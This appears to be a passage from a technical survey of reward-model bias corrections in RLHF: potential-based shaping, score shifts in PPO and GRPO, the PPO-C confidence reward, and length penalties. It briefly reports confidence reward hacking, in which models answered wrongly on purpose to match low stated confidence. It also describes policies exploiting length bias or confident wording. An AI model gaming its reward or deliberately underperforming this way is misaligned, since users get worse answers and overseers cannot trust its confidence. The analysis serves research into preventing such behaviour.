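*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition removes the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last state to remove its potential. All the potentials in between therefore cancel, and the last step requires the potential of a finished response to be zero.

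For example, suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.5, and the potentials after each of four tokens are 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0. The added rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.9, which sum to −0.5. The added rewards for any other response to the same prompt also sum to −0.5, even if its intermediate potentials are different. Over a whole response, potential-based shaping is therefore a prompt shift, and by the formula for $\pi^*$ it leaves the optimum unchanged when there is a KL penalty.

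A debiasing term can't be potential-based shaping, because it has to change the total reward of a padded response relative to an unpadded response to the same prompt. The padding penalty could be written as a potential by giving the finished padded response a potential of −1.5 instead of zero, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this leftover final potential as the part that can change the optimal policy. The penalty would then be an ordinary attribute term, without the theorem's guarantee.

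Potential-based shaping can still affect how quickly a policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning updates as starting from different value estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action. It does not automatically extend to neural networks such as those in PPO.

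Recent papers on language models use "reward shaping" more loosely. Fu and colleagues apply the term to clipping, standardising and sigmoid transforms of the reward model's score, most of which change the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma uses it only for rewards added to a task reward, and calls it "reward replacement" when a learned reward replaces the task reward. A developer therefore can't tell from a method's name alone whether the 1999 guarantee applies.

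### Why shifts and scales matter in real runs

The formula describes the model that perfect optimisation would produce. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates this result only when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough. PPO fell short when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but DPO achieved more reward for the same KL divergence, even when PPO received the true reward instead of a learned one. When training stops short of the optimum, prompt shifts and rescaling can affect the trained model.

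A shift can make the updates noisier. PPO is a policy-gradient method, and in the basic form of these methods, each sampled response becomes more likely in proportion to its score. If responses A and B each have probability 0.5, sampling A pushes the policy towards A by half of A's score, and sampling B pushes it away from A by half of B's score. The following table leaves out the KL penalty.

| Scores of A and B | Push towards A if A is sampled | Push towards A if B is sampled | Average |
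|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the average push, so it has no effect in the long run. But with scores of 11 and 10, a single sample gives almost no information about which response is better. The standard deviation of the push is 21 times as large as with scores of 1 and 0, so an equally precise average needs 441 times as many samples. Centring the scores removes the noise entirely in this example.

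PPO normally does the centring by subtracting the value model's estimate from the return, so the centring is only as accurate as that estimate. The value model often starts from the reward model's weights, so its first estimates may fit the uncorrected scores. A correction that lowers every score by 0.60 doesn't change the optimum, but it lowers the advantages by up to 0.60 until the value model adjusts to the new scores. In the four-token example from the first section, this drop made PPO lower the probability of every token.

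Large scores cause a related problem in the value model, which learns by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the return. Fu and colleagues argue that large, variable returns make this learning harder, and that the resulting errors carry over into the advantages and make policy updates too aggressive. Their experiments fit this explanation. Bounding the scores made the value model's loss more stable, and it helped less with GRPO, which has no value model.

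Clipping can prevent a shift in the scores from cancelling out, even on average. If the value estimates are far too low, responses A and B both have positive advantages. With several updates on the same batch, PPO can raise the probability of each sampled response until the increase reaches the 20% limit. After that, the difference between their scores no longer matters. This does not happen with a single update per batch.

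Training also runs for a limited number of steps, and larger scores can move the policy further in that time, so rescaling may act partly like a change in the learning rate. Anyone comparing corrected and uncorrected runs should therefore measure how far each policy has moved from its starting model, because an apparent reduction in bias may only mean that the corrected policy has learned less.

GRPO's standard form standardises the scores within each group before the update, which cancels any rescaling and any shift shared by all responses to a prompt. The scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do the halved scores. Halving the scores therefore has no effect, so it is no longer equivalent to doubling $\beta$. Subtracting 1.5 from the first score for padding still changes the update, because the standardised scores become 0, 1.22 and −1.22.

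### Comparing scores across prompts

The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change the loss, and this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much scores differ between prompts. They used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, they accounted for 26% of the variation in the human ratings and 45% to 65% of the variation in scores from a larger set of reward models and AI judges.

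These differences make it risky to use one threshold or one nonlinear function for all prompts. Suppose a second prompt has three responses of the same quality as those in the earlier example, but the reward model scores them 7, 6 and 5. A sigmoid centred at 1 turns these scores into 0.998, 0.993 and 0.982. At a $\beta$ of 1 the optimal probabilities are 0.336, 0.334 and 0.330, so the policy learns almost nothing from this prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) therefore subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying a nonlinear transform. Subtracting the same amount from every score for a prompt does not change the optimum by itself, but it can when a nonlinear transform follows.

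The differences in raw scores between prompts evidently contain some information about which prompts have better responses, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used the six reward models to select the best 30% of HelpSteer responses across all prompts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When they first subtracted the average score of separate reference responses to each prompt, the helpfulness of the selection fell for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

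This result applies to selecting training data, not to PPO, where the subtraction cancels at the optimum. A preliminary test also found no difference between models fine-tuned on the two selections. Still, a developer who uses the same scores to filter data and train a policy may need to centre them only for training.

Changing how the reward model is trained can make scores more comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require compared responses to answer the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the prompts' scores relative to one another, leaving only one constant undetermined for the whole dataset. The model can also be trained on ratings instead of pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models to match human ratings, with and without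 the part of the loss that compares each prompt's average score with its average rating. Including that part raised the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points, but accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% versus 76.1%).

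## Correcting a preference for stated confidence: PPO-C

The correction has to depend on both the stated confidence and the quality of the response, because high confidence is useful after a good response and misleading after a bad one. A fixed penalty on high confidence would therefore work poorly. PPO-C, which Leng and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what is left, and uses the confidence to raise or lower that score. This adjustment is an attribute term, so it can change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher.

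### The procedure

For each batch of responses, PPO-C has five steps:

1. Ask for confidence. A quarter of the single-turn prompts carry an instruction to answer first and then rate confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness" from 0 to 10. Responses to all other prompts keep their ordinary scores.
2. Remove the rating from the response and divide it by 10, which gives a stated confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. A missing rating counts as 0.5.
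3. Score the rest of the response with the unmodified reward model. Call this score $\hat r$.
4. Update a running average of these scores, $\bar r_t = \alpha\, m_t + (1-\alpha)\,\bar r_{t-1}$, where $m_t$ is the mean score in the current batch and $\alpha$ is 0.1.
5. Calculate the reward that PPO will use, with $w$ set to 2:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Step 2 removes the reward model's direct preference for high numbers, and step 5 gives the policy a reason to choose its number with care. If the running average is 1, the formula gives these rewards:

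| Score without the rating | Reward at 9 out of 10 | Reward at 1 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| −1 | −2.6 | 0.6 |

High stated confidence raises the score after the better response and lowers it after the worse one. A missing rating leaves the score unchanged, so a policy that would otherwise write 9 after a poor response gets a higher score by omitting the rating (−1 instead of −2.6).

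The confidence rating comes at the very end of the response, where a changed score has its strongest direct effect, so the correction reaches the rating almost in full.

Leng and colleagues asked for confidence in only 25% of single-turn prompts because of an experiment with PPO-M, their method that fine-tunes the reward model. As the share rose from 25% to 50% and then 100%, the policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that tests general helpfulness, fell from 8.05 to 7.88 and then 7.74. They suspect that repeating one instruction makes the prompts less diverse. Calibration showed no consistent trend.

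### The most profitable number to state

The analysis in this part and the next two is a derivation from the formula, not a finding of Leng and colleagues. At $w = 2$ the formula simplifies to

$$r = \bar r + 2s\,(\hat r - \bar r)$$

The stated confidence scales the difference between a response's reward and the average reward. A confidence of 1 doubles this difference, and a confidence of 0 removes it, so the response receives the average reward whatever its original score. High confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average responses and lowers it for below-average ones.

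When the policy states its confidence $s$, the response is complete and its score is fixed, but the policy can only estimate that score. If the expected score is $\mu$, the expected reward is $\bar r + 2s(\mu - \bar r)$. This is linear in $s$, so an intermediate value is never the single best choice. The best $s$ is 1 if $\mu$ is above the average $\bar r$ and 0 if it is below.

Suppose right answers score 3, wrong answers score −1 and the running average is 1. The expected rewards are then:

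| Chance that the answer is right | State 0 | State the true chance | State 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 3.88 | 4.20 |

In this table, the model never gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. PPO-C's reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, which would give the highest average reward for doing so.

A theorem shows where the formula goes wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study rewards that pay $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one at stated confidence $c$. One condition they prove necessary for a sound scheme is

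$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}$$

As confidence approaches 1, a further increase must therefore gain less and less reward when the answer is right, compared with what it loses when the answer is wrong. In the example, the PPO-C reward is $1 + 4c$ for a right answer and $1 - 4c$ for a wrong one. Raising confidence adds as much reward for a right answer as it removes for a wrong one, whatever the confidence level, so the condition holds only at $c = 0.5$.

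The point at which the best stated confidence switches from 0 to 1 is also wrong for calibration. When all right answers have one score and all wrong answers another, an answer's expected score exceeds the average exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the policy's overall accuracy on the training prompts. This threshold rises as the policy improves. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a stated confidence of 0 earns the most expected reward for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

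Suppose half of that policy's answers are certain to be right and the other half are right 80% of the time. The policy follows the incentive and writes a confidence of 10 after the first half and 0 after the second. Its ECE is then 0.40, which is very poor, although its AUC is a respectable 0.78. Fully optimising PPO-C's reward would teach this policy to separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, but not to state the probability that each is right.

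### Why trained policies do not reach the extremes

The KL penalty alone would not keep a policy away from 0 and 10. For a given response, the optimal policy's probability of writing each number is proportional to the starting probability times $e^{w(\hat r - \bar r)s/\beta}$. Leng and colleagues started their Llama3-8B runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01. At that value, a reward only 0.1 above average multiplies the odds of writing 9 rather than 8 by 7.4.

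Limited training is a more likely reason. The runs made one pass through 20,480 prompts with a small learning rate, and fewer than a quarter of the prompts asked for confidence. The policy also learns only from the numbers it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this limit for reinforcement learning with confidence rewards in general.

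Suppose a policy writes 8 and 10 equally often, and the value model has learned to predict the average of the two rewards. After a response that scores 2 points below average, the advantage is +0.4 for writing 8 and −0.4 for writing 10. The policy shifts towards 8, but it gets no information about 3, which would have earned a much higher reward, until it happens to write a 3.

Stopping early may therefore be part of why PPO-C can achieve a low ECE. A policy that starts out overconfident gives more moderate confidence scores before it reaches the extremes, and the best point to stop training depends on the test questions. More training on the same reward could make calibration worse.

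### The weight on quality

The formula for any $w$ can also be written as

$$r = \bar r + (\hat r - \bar r)\,\big[1 + w(s - 0.5)\big]$$

The bracket is the weight on the response's own score in the reward. Depending on the stated confidence, it ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 at $w = 0.5$ and from 0 to 2 at $w = 2$.

All responses with a rating of 0 earn the same reward, however good they are, because their weight is 0. A policy that has learned to write 0 after its answers to hard questions would have no incentive to improve those answers unless it could make them good enough to beat the average. A rating of 10 doubles the score differences between responses, which affects the optimal policy in the same way as halving the KL coefficient. A policy that usually writes 9 or 10 is therefore optimised more strongly on prompts that ask for confidence than on other prompts.

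Above $w = 2$, the weight can become negative. At $w = 3$ and a running average of 1, a response that scores −1 earns 2 if the policy states zero confidence, and one that scores −5 earns 4. The policy could then gain by making a bad answer worse. In training with other badly designed rewards, Tan and colleagues observed models answering wrongly on purpose to match their low confidence, which they call confidence reward hacking. Leng and colleagues use $w = 2$, the largest value that avoids a negative weight.

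The weight applies to everything in $\hat r$, including other biases. If length bias adds 0.8 to a padded response's score, it adds 1.6 to the reward at a rating of 10. Length bias can also lift a mediocre response above the average, and PPO-C then rewards high confidence in it. Removing the numerical rating before scoring also doesn't remove a preference for confident wording. Hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure", which lowered scores in Fein and colleagues' audit, stay in the response when PPO-C scores it. The policy could learn to write confidently while giving a low rating.

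### One average for all prompts

PPO-C compares every response with the same running average, but Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within one prompt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also notes this weakness.

In the earlier example, the two prompts have equally good responses, but these score 2, 1 and 0 on the first prompt and 7, 6 and 5 on the second. The average score over both prompts is 3.5.

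| Prompt | Scores | Most profitable rating | Rewards at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 0 | 0 for all three | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Second | 7, 6, 5 | 10 for all three | 10.5, 8.5, 6.5 |

The offset pushes confidence down on the first prompt and up on the second, even for the worst response. It also disrupts the learning of quality, because the differences between responses vanish on the first prompt and double on the second. PPO-C multiplies the offset by the stated confidence, so the offset does not cancel out at the optimum as it would in ordinary PPO.

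Comparing each response with the average for its own prompt would remove the offset, but it would also discard differences in how well the policy handles each prompt, which stated confidence should express. Even if every response to an easy question is right, some score below that prompt's average, and the policy would get the most reward by stating zero confidence in them. A single average across prompts keeps these differences but mixes them with arbitrary offsets.

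### The settings studies

Leng and colleagues varied $w$ and $\alpha$ on Llama3-8B and tried a variant of the formula. They tested each trained policy on six question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), SciQ, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), object counting, and professional knowledge. The policy had to answer without written reasoning. The ECE and AUC columns are unweighted means of their published results on the six sets.

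| Formula | $w$ | $\alpha$ | Mean ECE | Mean AUC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.542 | 8.03 |
| Standard | 1 | 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.532 | 7.91 |
| Standard | 2 | 0.1 | 0.334 | 0.542 | 7.87 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | 0.456 | 0.511 | 7.97 |
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 0.373 | 0.542 | 7.97 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.390 | 0.545 | 8.05 |
| Threshold | 1 | 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.522 | 7.76 |
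| Threshold | 0.5 | 0 | 0.449 | 0.527 | 7.79 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 0.434 | 0.530 | 8.03 |

These results come without error margins, and MT-Bench is small, so differences of about 0.1 in its score may be noise.

#### The strength of the correction

Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046. It also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87 and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, from 14.7 to 13.7. Leng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between calibration and instruction-following, and chose $w = 2$ because calibration was their main aim. On SciQ, however, $w = 1$ gave a lower ECE than $w = 2$ (0.009 against 0.032).

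Mean AUC was the same at 0.5 and 2. The policy's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. This would be expected if the policy had mainly learned to state lower confidence everywhere.

The published figures allow a rough check. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. If this holds for the standard formula, the averages were:

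| Question set | Accuracy at $w = 2$ | Average confidence at $w = 0.5$ | Average confidence at $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Object counting | 51% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Professional knowledge | 48% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | 45% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Average confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five sets. Even at $w = 2$, the policy was more confident on GSM8K, where it got 10% of answers right, than on CommonsenseQA, where it got 77% right. Much of the large improvement on CommonsenseQA therefore occurred because accuracy there happened to be close to the new, lower confidence.

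#### The running average

With $\alpha = 0$, the average stays at its starting value, the mean score on the evaluation set used when the reward model was trained. PPO raises the policy's scores during training, so more and more responses score above the fixed average, and stating high confidence raises the reward for nearly all of them. The results fit this prediction closely. On GSM8K, ECE was 0.8832 and accuracy was 0.1168, which add up to exactly 1, and AUC was exactly 0.5, as they would be if the policy wrote 10 out of 10 after every answer.

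With $\alpha = 1$, the average is the mean of the current batch. This was much better than a fixed average but worse than $\alpha = 0.1$ in mean ECE, possibly because the mean of a single batch is noisier. If batches are independent and scores are stable, a running average with $\alpha = 0.1$ is as precise as the mean of 19 batches.

However, the smoother average reacts more slowly. If the mean score rises by 0.02 per batch, a running average with $\alpha = 0.1$ settles 0.18 below the current mean, which slightly favours high confidence. The starting value also matters for some time. Leng and colleagues collected responses in 40 batches of 512. If the average updates once per batch, the starting value keeps more than 10% of the weight until the 22nd update.

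Leng and colleagues write that $\alpha = 0$ was worse than 0.1 on both calibration and MT-Bench. Their figures support this for the threshold variant, but with the standard formula the MT-Bench score was higher at 0 than at 0.1 (7.97 against 7.87).

#### The threshold variant

The variant uses the running average only to decide the direction of the correction. The size depends on the absolute value of the score:

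$$r = \begin{cases} \hat r + w\,|\hat r|\,(s - 0.5) & \text{if } \hat r \ge \bar r \\ \hat r - w\,|\hat r|\,(s - 0.5) & \text{if } \hat r < \bar r \end{cases}$$

With an average of 1 and $w = 1$, a response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.2 at a confidence rating of 9 and 1.8 at a rating of 1. A response that scores −1 gets −1.4 at a rating of 9 and −0.6 at a rating of 1.

Leng and colleagues consider the variant a viable alternative. Its mean ECE was slightly lower than the standard formula's at $w = 0.5$ and the same at $w = 1$. However, all 18 results for the variant at $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ also appear in the paper as the results of a PPO-M run, in a comparison of two ways to train the reward model, so at least one set must be mislabelled. The PPO-M set is more likely to be the mislabelled one, because it disagrees with the paper's main results for PPO-M.

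The formula also has two weaknesses that the standard one lacks. First, the size of the correction depends on the score's distance from zero, but reward scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score would therefore change the incentives. In the standard formula, the running average would shift by the same constant, so the incentives would stay the same. Second, a response that scores exactly 0 gives the policy no reason to state one confidence number over another.

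The reward also jumps when the score reaches the average. With an average of 1, $w = 1$ and a rating of 10, a response that scores 1.00 gets a reward of 1.50, and one that scores 0.99 gets about 0.50. With a rating of 0, the jump goes the other way, and the response with the lower score gets about 1 point more. In the standard formula, the correction shrinks to zero as the score approaches the average, so a small error in the score causes only a small error in the reward.

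### Later work on PPO-C

A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of PPO-C and no paper that uses it as a baseline. The evidence for it therefore comes from runs by Leng, Huang and colleagues on two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and they studied the effect of different settings only on Llama3-8B. They have released their code and a Llama3-8B model trained with the unmodified reward model, so others could repeat the runs.

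Later papers mostly cite the work as background. For instance, *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) credits PPO-M and PPO-C with reducing ECE while maintaining accuracy, but it describes both as calibrating the reward model, which PPO-C does not change. Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models still prefer stated confidence, but their remedy changes the reward model's internal activity instead of its score.

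The most relevant criticism applies to all corrections that target a single bias. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such methods and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. Leng and colleagues tested PPO-C for calibration, accuracy and helpfulness, which would not reveal whether it made responses longer or more sycophantic. Correcting a different bias can also affect confidence. In Lamparth and colleagues' training runs, a length penalty made the policy overconfident, so a developer who combines PPO-C with a length penalty would need to measure confidence again with both in place.

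## Subtracting the effect of length, formatting or agreement

A program can count characters or bullet points exactly, so correcting for length or formatting requires no extra output from the policy. The hard part is deciding how much to subtract from the score. Developers can fix this amount in advance or estimate it from scored responses. Correcting for agreement also requires a detector for agreement.

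### A fixed penalty per character

The simplest correction subtracts the same amount for every character:

$$r'(x) = r(x) - \alpha\,|x|$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of the response in characters. Huang and colleagues tested this penalty with $\alpha = 0.001$, so 1,000 extra characters lower the reward by 1 point.

The effect of subtracting 0.001 points per character depends on the reward model. If length bias adds 0.0002 points per character, the penalty leaves −0.0008, so the model now prefers short answers four times as strongly as it preferred long ones. If the bias adds 0.01 points per character, the penalty removes only a tenth of it. Huang and colleagues saw both over-correction and under-correction when they used reward models to rank language models. The penalty made InternLM2-7B's rankings worse and had no effect on those of Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores vary over a much larger range.

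The right penalty also depends on how much the responses differ in length. The difference is less than 600 characters in 60% of RewardBench pairs but in fewer than 40% of AlpacaEval pairs, so the same $\alpha$ changes the AlpacaEval comparisons more. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the penalty reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length only from 0.293 to 0.209.

### Estimating the trend from scored responses

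Huang and colleagues' own methods measure the trend instead of assuming one. They take a large set of scored responses, estimate the typical score at each length, and subtract it. The simpler version uses a local average:

$$\hat b(c) = \mathrm{mean}\{\, r(x_j) : |c(x_j) - c| < d \,\}, \qquad r'(x) = r(x) - \hat b(c(x))$$

As before, $c$ is the attribute, here length, and $d$ sets how close in length a response must be to be included in the average. A small $d$ leaves few responses to average, while a large $d$ smooths out the trend.

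Locally weighted regression reduces this problem by fitting a straight line around each length $c$. It chooses the intercept $u$ and slope $v$ that minimise

$$\sum_j w_j\,\big(r(x_j) - u - v\,c(x_j)\big)^2, \qquad w_j = \left(1 - \left(\frac{|c(x_j)-c|}{h}\right)^3\right)^3$$

and then sets $\hat b(c) = u + v\,c$. Responses close to $c$ in length count most, and those at a distance of $h$ or more don't count at all. The developer chooses what fraction of the data each fit uses, and $h$ widens where responses are sparse. The full procedure, called LOWESS, then repeats the fit with less weight on responses far from the curve, so that a few unusual scores cannot bend it. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

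Both methods rest on three assumptions:

1. Independence: the lengths of two responses contain no information about which deserves the higher score. At any pair of lengths, the true difference averages zero.
2. Density: there are enough scored responses near every length.
3. Smoothness: the bias changes gradually, so responses of similar length have a similar bias.

The following example applies both methods to five invented responses. The local average uses $d = 250$. The regression uses all five responses for each fit and omits the repeated fits.

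| Length | Score | Local average | Corrected score | Regression estimate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 400 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 600 | 0.9 | 1.20 | −0.30 | 1.16 | −0.26 |
| 800 | 1.3 | 1.40 | −0.10 | 1.47 | −0.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 0.35 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

The longest response has the highest raw score, but either correction ranks the 400-character response first because it scores far above what is typical for its length. The two methods differ most for the shortest and longest responses. The shortest has only longer neighbours, so its local average is too high, and the longest has only shorter neighbours, so its local average is too low. Both errors leave some of the preference for length. A fitted line largely avoids them because it follows the slope.

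### Results on benchmarks and in DPO training

On RewardBench, the local average reduced the mean absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.039, and regression reduced it to 0.023. Regression raised the benchmark score by an average of 2.93 points over the 33 reward models, or 3.11 points when combined with the fixed penalty. Subtracting a linear penalty before the regression should in theory make no difference, because the fitted lines absorb it, so the extra 0.18 points probably come from the implementation. A few models got worse, by about 1 point at most. The correction reversed few preferences in models with little length bias, which a fixed penalty cannot guarantee.

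These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because RewardBench favours short answers. Always choosing the shorter response gives 60% accuracy on the whole benchmark and 90% on its hardest chat questions. Huang and colleagues multiplied the estimated trend by a constant $\gamma$ before subtracting it. The best average result came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which subtracts more than the estimated trend, so the corrected reward favours short answers.

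The same method works for formatting if $c$ counts headers, lists and bold text. This raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two attributes overlap, which their method does not account for.

To test the correction in training, they took about 60,000 prompts with five responses each, which other researchers had sampled from the same language models. They scored the responses, paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt, and trained on these pairs with DPO, not PPO. The table compares regression-corrected scores with raw ones. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model and a statistical adjustment reduces the effect of length.

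| Language model and reward model | Win rate, raw | Win rate, corrected | Characters, raw | Characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.82% | 51.37% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.00% | 50.49% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.79% | 69.54% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.21% | 70.45% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The fixed penalty achieved much of this gain, reaching 48.41% for Llama with GRM and 67.46% for Gemma with FsfairX. Each pair came from a single model, so the average length differences were smaller here than on AlpacaEval, which may be why a penalty of 0.001 was about right.

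DPO also lowered the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. For Gemma with FsfairX, the average fell from 63.69 to 55.28 when DPO used raw reward scores. Both corrections reduced this loss. In a Llama pairing, the average was 62.69 before DPO, 60.94 after DPO with raw reward scores, 61.83 with regression and 62.11 with the fixed penalty.

In this set-up the policy never writes new responses for the reward model to score, so training cannot uncover responses that exploit weaknesses in the correction. Best-of-$N$ selection is a somewhat harder test. Fein and colleagues used it to compare the regression with their own method, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's activations. On 512 AlpacaEval prompts with 64 candidates each, their method left a weaker correlation between score and length within prompts than the regression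 did, and achieved better length-controlled win rates.

A likely reason is that the regression pools all prompts. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard question, the shorter answer to each question scored 0.1 higher, but the hard question had longer answers and higher scores. A straight line fitted to all four answers therefore rises by 0.12 per 100 characters. Subtracting this trend more than doubles the existing preference for the shorter answer, from 0.1 to 0.22.

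### Length penalties in online training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested a length penalty inside PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). The corrected reward was

$$r' = r + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is a length in tokens that the policy should not exceed and $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the scores in a batch. This is a fixed penalty of $\sigma/N$ per token plus a constant. Because $\sigma$ grows with the reward model's scale, the formula avoids the worst problem of a fixed $\alpha$. However, $N$ still depends on the task: *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used this penalty as a baseline with $N$ at 250 for dialogue and 100 for summarisation.

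On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, the average response was 59 tokens before PPO, 94 after ordinary PPO and 72 after PPO with the penalty. Language models simulating human judges preferred responses from the penalised run to those of ordinary PPO in only 44% of comparisons. The model before PPO did worse, at 37%, so the penalised run seems to have kept part of the improvement. The judges may favour longer responses.

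The length penalty may have failed on WebGPT because it opposed nearly all of the reward signal. When Singhal and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, just 2% of the reward gained in ordinary PPO remained, so the policy had learned almost nothing from the reward model except to write more. This explains the failure on Stack less well, since 53% of the gain there remained at similar lengths.

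Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtraction itself is the problem. Each token removed earns the same bonus whether the response is good or bad, so a policy can raise its reward by writing less without answering better. In their GRPO runs, every strength of subtracted penalty that they tried reduced the task reward as responses quickly became shorter. They multiply the reward by a length factor instead:

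$$r' = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of a response and $\bar\ell$ the average length in its group. At the same length, a good response loses more reward than a poor one. With $\alpha = 0.33$, for example, a response of 1.5 times the average length keeps 67% of its reward, and one of half the average length keeps 86%. A long response worth 0.6 then gets 0.40, still far more than the 0.09 for a short response worth 0.1. Subtracting a large enough length penalty instead could reverse their order.

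Multiplication works only if rewards are never negative. If a long, bad response scores −2, halving its reward to −1 raises it. Li and colleagues therefore first apply a sigmoid to the difference between each response's score and that of a reference response. Multiplication also doesn't stop length from dominating when all the responses in a group have the same low reward. Their multiplied rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO's standardisation scales up even small differences, so the policy is trained to write less as strongly as if the differences were large.

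Two Qwen3 models were trained on chat prompts, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The AlpacaEval scores here are adjusted for length, but the Arena-Hard scores are not.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with length factor | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
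| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The length factor prevented most of the growth in length without lowering either score. This is the best evidence that correcting for length can work in online training, though it comes from GRPO rather than PPO. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, undervalues long correct answers in mathematics, according to Fein and colleagues' audit. Training on its scores nevertheless roughly doubled the length of chat responses, so a developer who had audited it only on mathematics would have corrected in the wrong direction.

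For chat, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so doubling a response's length lowers its reward by roughly 0.1%. Such a small factor can still matter because the sigmoid shrinks the differences between high scores. Two responses that score 1 and 0 points above the reference get rewards of 0.73 and 0.50, and length makes no practical difference. If they score 8 and 7 points above it, their rewards differ by only 0.0006, and the length factor can decide which is higher. The policy would then learn quality first and brevity later, which fits the runs, where length rose early in training and then fell.

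In the same setting, Li and colleagues subtracted the penalty only from responses whose reward exceeded a threshold. At every threshold they tested, the task reward was lower than with plain GRPO and responses became shorter than the starting model's.

### The smallest penalty on agreement

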